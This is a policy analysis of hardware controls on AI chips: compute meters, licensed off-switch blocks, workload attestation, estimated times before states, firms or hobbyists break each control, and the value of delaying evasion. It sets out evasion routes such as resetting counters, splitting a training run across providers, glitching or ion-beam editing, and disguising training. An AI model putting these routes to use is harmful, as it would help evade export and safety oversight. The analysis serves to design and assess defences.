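A meter counts a chip's operations so that an authority can see how much computing its owner has done. It works only if the owner cannot reset the count. Nvidia's H100 already tracks its arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power use, but Ansari considers these counters the weakest basis for a control. Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and firmware can access them. The closest precedent is the page count on a simple printer cartridge chip, which refillers learned to rewrite. A method of resetting such a counter would probably work on every GPU of the same model until Nvidia changed the firmware. A meter in a separate, protected processor would last longer, but nobody has built one for this purpose.

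The owner may not need to attack the meter. In an example that Ansari takes from RAND, a developer splits the training of a language model, 5.8 × 10²³ operations, into 58 runs of 10²² each and spreads them among providers. Every meter is accurate, but nobody adds up the readings. O'Gara and colleagues describe a similar weakness in limits on cluster size, where an attacker who compromises a few devices could use them to pass results between clusters meant to be separate, without breaking the rest.

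### Embedded off-switches

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the full design for the thousands of off-switches, or security blocks, scattered across a chip. A block might, for example, route data left or right depending on the first bit of the address. If enough blocks stop, the chip's results are useless.

A block cannot run without a licence from the authoriser. Its allowance is zero when the chip powers on, so it generates a random number and sends it out through the chip. The authoriser signs a licence for that number. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance, then subtracts one for each operation. Because the number is random and 128 bits long, an old licence will almost certainly not work again. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, licensed twice a day for five years, would use about 36 trillion numbers, and the chance that a new number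 matched any of them would be about 10⁻²⁵.

Each block in the main design contains only the authoriser's public key, fixed in the circuit, so there is no secret for an attacker to extract by power analysis. This answers part of Ansari's doubt about whether 40,000 transistors per block would be enough. Ansari's concern about room for glitch detectors remains, although an attacker would have to glitch thousands of blocks that run their checks at different random moments.

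Editing the blocks with an ion beam would be no easier. Suppose each edit has a 99.9% chance of leaving the neighbouring circuits intact. A chip would then have about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000 edits. Even if the chance per edit were 99.99%, only 37% of chips would survive. At a minute per edit, one chip would take a week. At the $350 an hour reported for Tarnovsky's microscope in 2010, the work would cost about $58,000, more than the chip is worth. Petrie adds that the details of the newest chips are too small for most ion beams to edit.

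A logical flaw shared by all the blocks is the greater danger, because no update could remove it. Petrie proposes using several different block designs in each chip, so that no single flaw unlocks everything. Attackers might also find a way to run programs using only parts of the chip that no block controls.

One of these designs replaces the random number generator with a counter, in case the generator proves predictable. Another uses secret keys, in case quantum computers defeat public-key signatures. The most unusual design uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authoriser a copy, and for each licence the block asks for 50 of these bits, chosen at random. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper has seen at most 5,000 bits, so he knows about half of the next 50 and has to guess the other 25. There are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possibilities, and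 trying them all at one per second would take a little over a year. Petrie assumes roughly monthly licences over five years. Frequent restarts would use up the secret sooner, because each one sets the allowance back to zero and the chip then needs a new licence.

Outside the chip, the authoriser has to protect its signing key from saboteurs as well as thieves, because destroying every copy would disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends backups, separate keys for different batches, and a rule that several independent parties must cooperate to sign. The design would also take the chip company years of work, and no product like it has faced attackers. Petrie wants it to withstand an attack by a billion-dollar secret project, and ideally an attack by a state.

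### Reports on workloads

A report on workloads is a signed statement about what the chips did, such as how much computing a training run used or which data went into it. It relies on attestation keys and a protected area where the measuring software runs. Researchers have broken this protection on current Intel and AMD server processors, and a key stolen from one machine works for others. Ansari quotes RAND's warning that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

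A measurement can mislead even if nobody tampers with it. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but the people running the models weren't trying to hide anything. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that an evader could add pointless calculations to disguise the training.

Another approach relies less on the chip. The developer regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model and a record of the data used. An inspector picks two successive copies, repeats the training between them on a trusted computer, and checks that the result matches. To cheat, the developer would need a false record that passes this test. But the method is immature, and it depends on the developer handing over records, which a smuggler wouldn't do.

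### Estimated survival times

The following ranges are estimates inferred from the record, and each is meant to contain the true figure about two times in three. A control counts as broken by hobbyists when someone publishes a method that works on one chip, and by a firm or state when it can use or hide 1,000 chips for less than the chips are worth to it, even if nobody else finds out.

| Control | Hobbyists | Firms | States |
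|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-based location checks | 3 to 10 years | 1 to 4 years | 6 months to 2 years |
| Expiring licences in firmware | 2 to 8 years | 1 to 4 years | 6 months to 2 years |
| Metering with existing counters | 6 months to 2 years | Under a year | Under 6 months |
| Embedded off-switches | More than 10 years | 4 to 12 years | 2 to 8 years |
| Workload reports, current servers | Already broken | Already broken | Already broken |
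| Workload reports, redesigned servers | 1 to 4 years | 6 months to 3 years | 3 to 18 months |

The estimates for location checks and licences start from the two years that newer consoles lasted against a software flaw. They are longer for hobbyists, because few own a data-centre GPU, and shorter for states. The off-switch estimates start from the six years for an unfixable flaw. They are somewhat higher because an attacker has to defeat several designs, and their ranges are wide because nobody has built such a switch. None of the ranges account for a stolen signing key, which could end any licensing scheme on the first day.

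### Is a delay of a few years enough?

These are short lives for a security system, but such controls may still be worth building. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that a mechanism can be valuable even if people can evade it, as long as evading it raises their costs. Delaying evasion may also be enough, because AI chips go out of date.

Suppose a chip model sells evenly for two years and stays useful for leading AI work until five years after its launch. The average chip then has four years of useful life. If an attacker breaks the control three years after launch, half of that use has already happened under the control.

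| Control breaks after | Share of useful life covered |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 6% |
| 2 years | 25% |
| 3 years | 50% |
| 4 years | 75% |

A firmware licence that lasted a year against a state would therefore achieve very little, while an off-switch that lasted four years would cover most of the chip's useful life, including the years when it is most valuable. A smuggler could store locked chips and wait for someone to break the lock, but the chips would lose value every month.

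This argument assumes that officials find out when the control breaks. If a state secretly defeats a location check after a year, the server will keep receiving correct replies, and officials may cut other enforcement because the chips seem to be where they should be. Hardware that reveals tampering, which Ansari recommends, would reduce this risk.

How long a control must last also depends on what a government gives up in return. If pings are added to existing export controls and then fail, the government still has the controls it started with. O'Gara and colleagues raise the possibility of relaxing export controls because chips can report on themselves, and say confidence in the mechanisms might then have to be "extremely high". A government that allowed chip sales to a rival on that basis could not take the chips back if the control failed.
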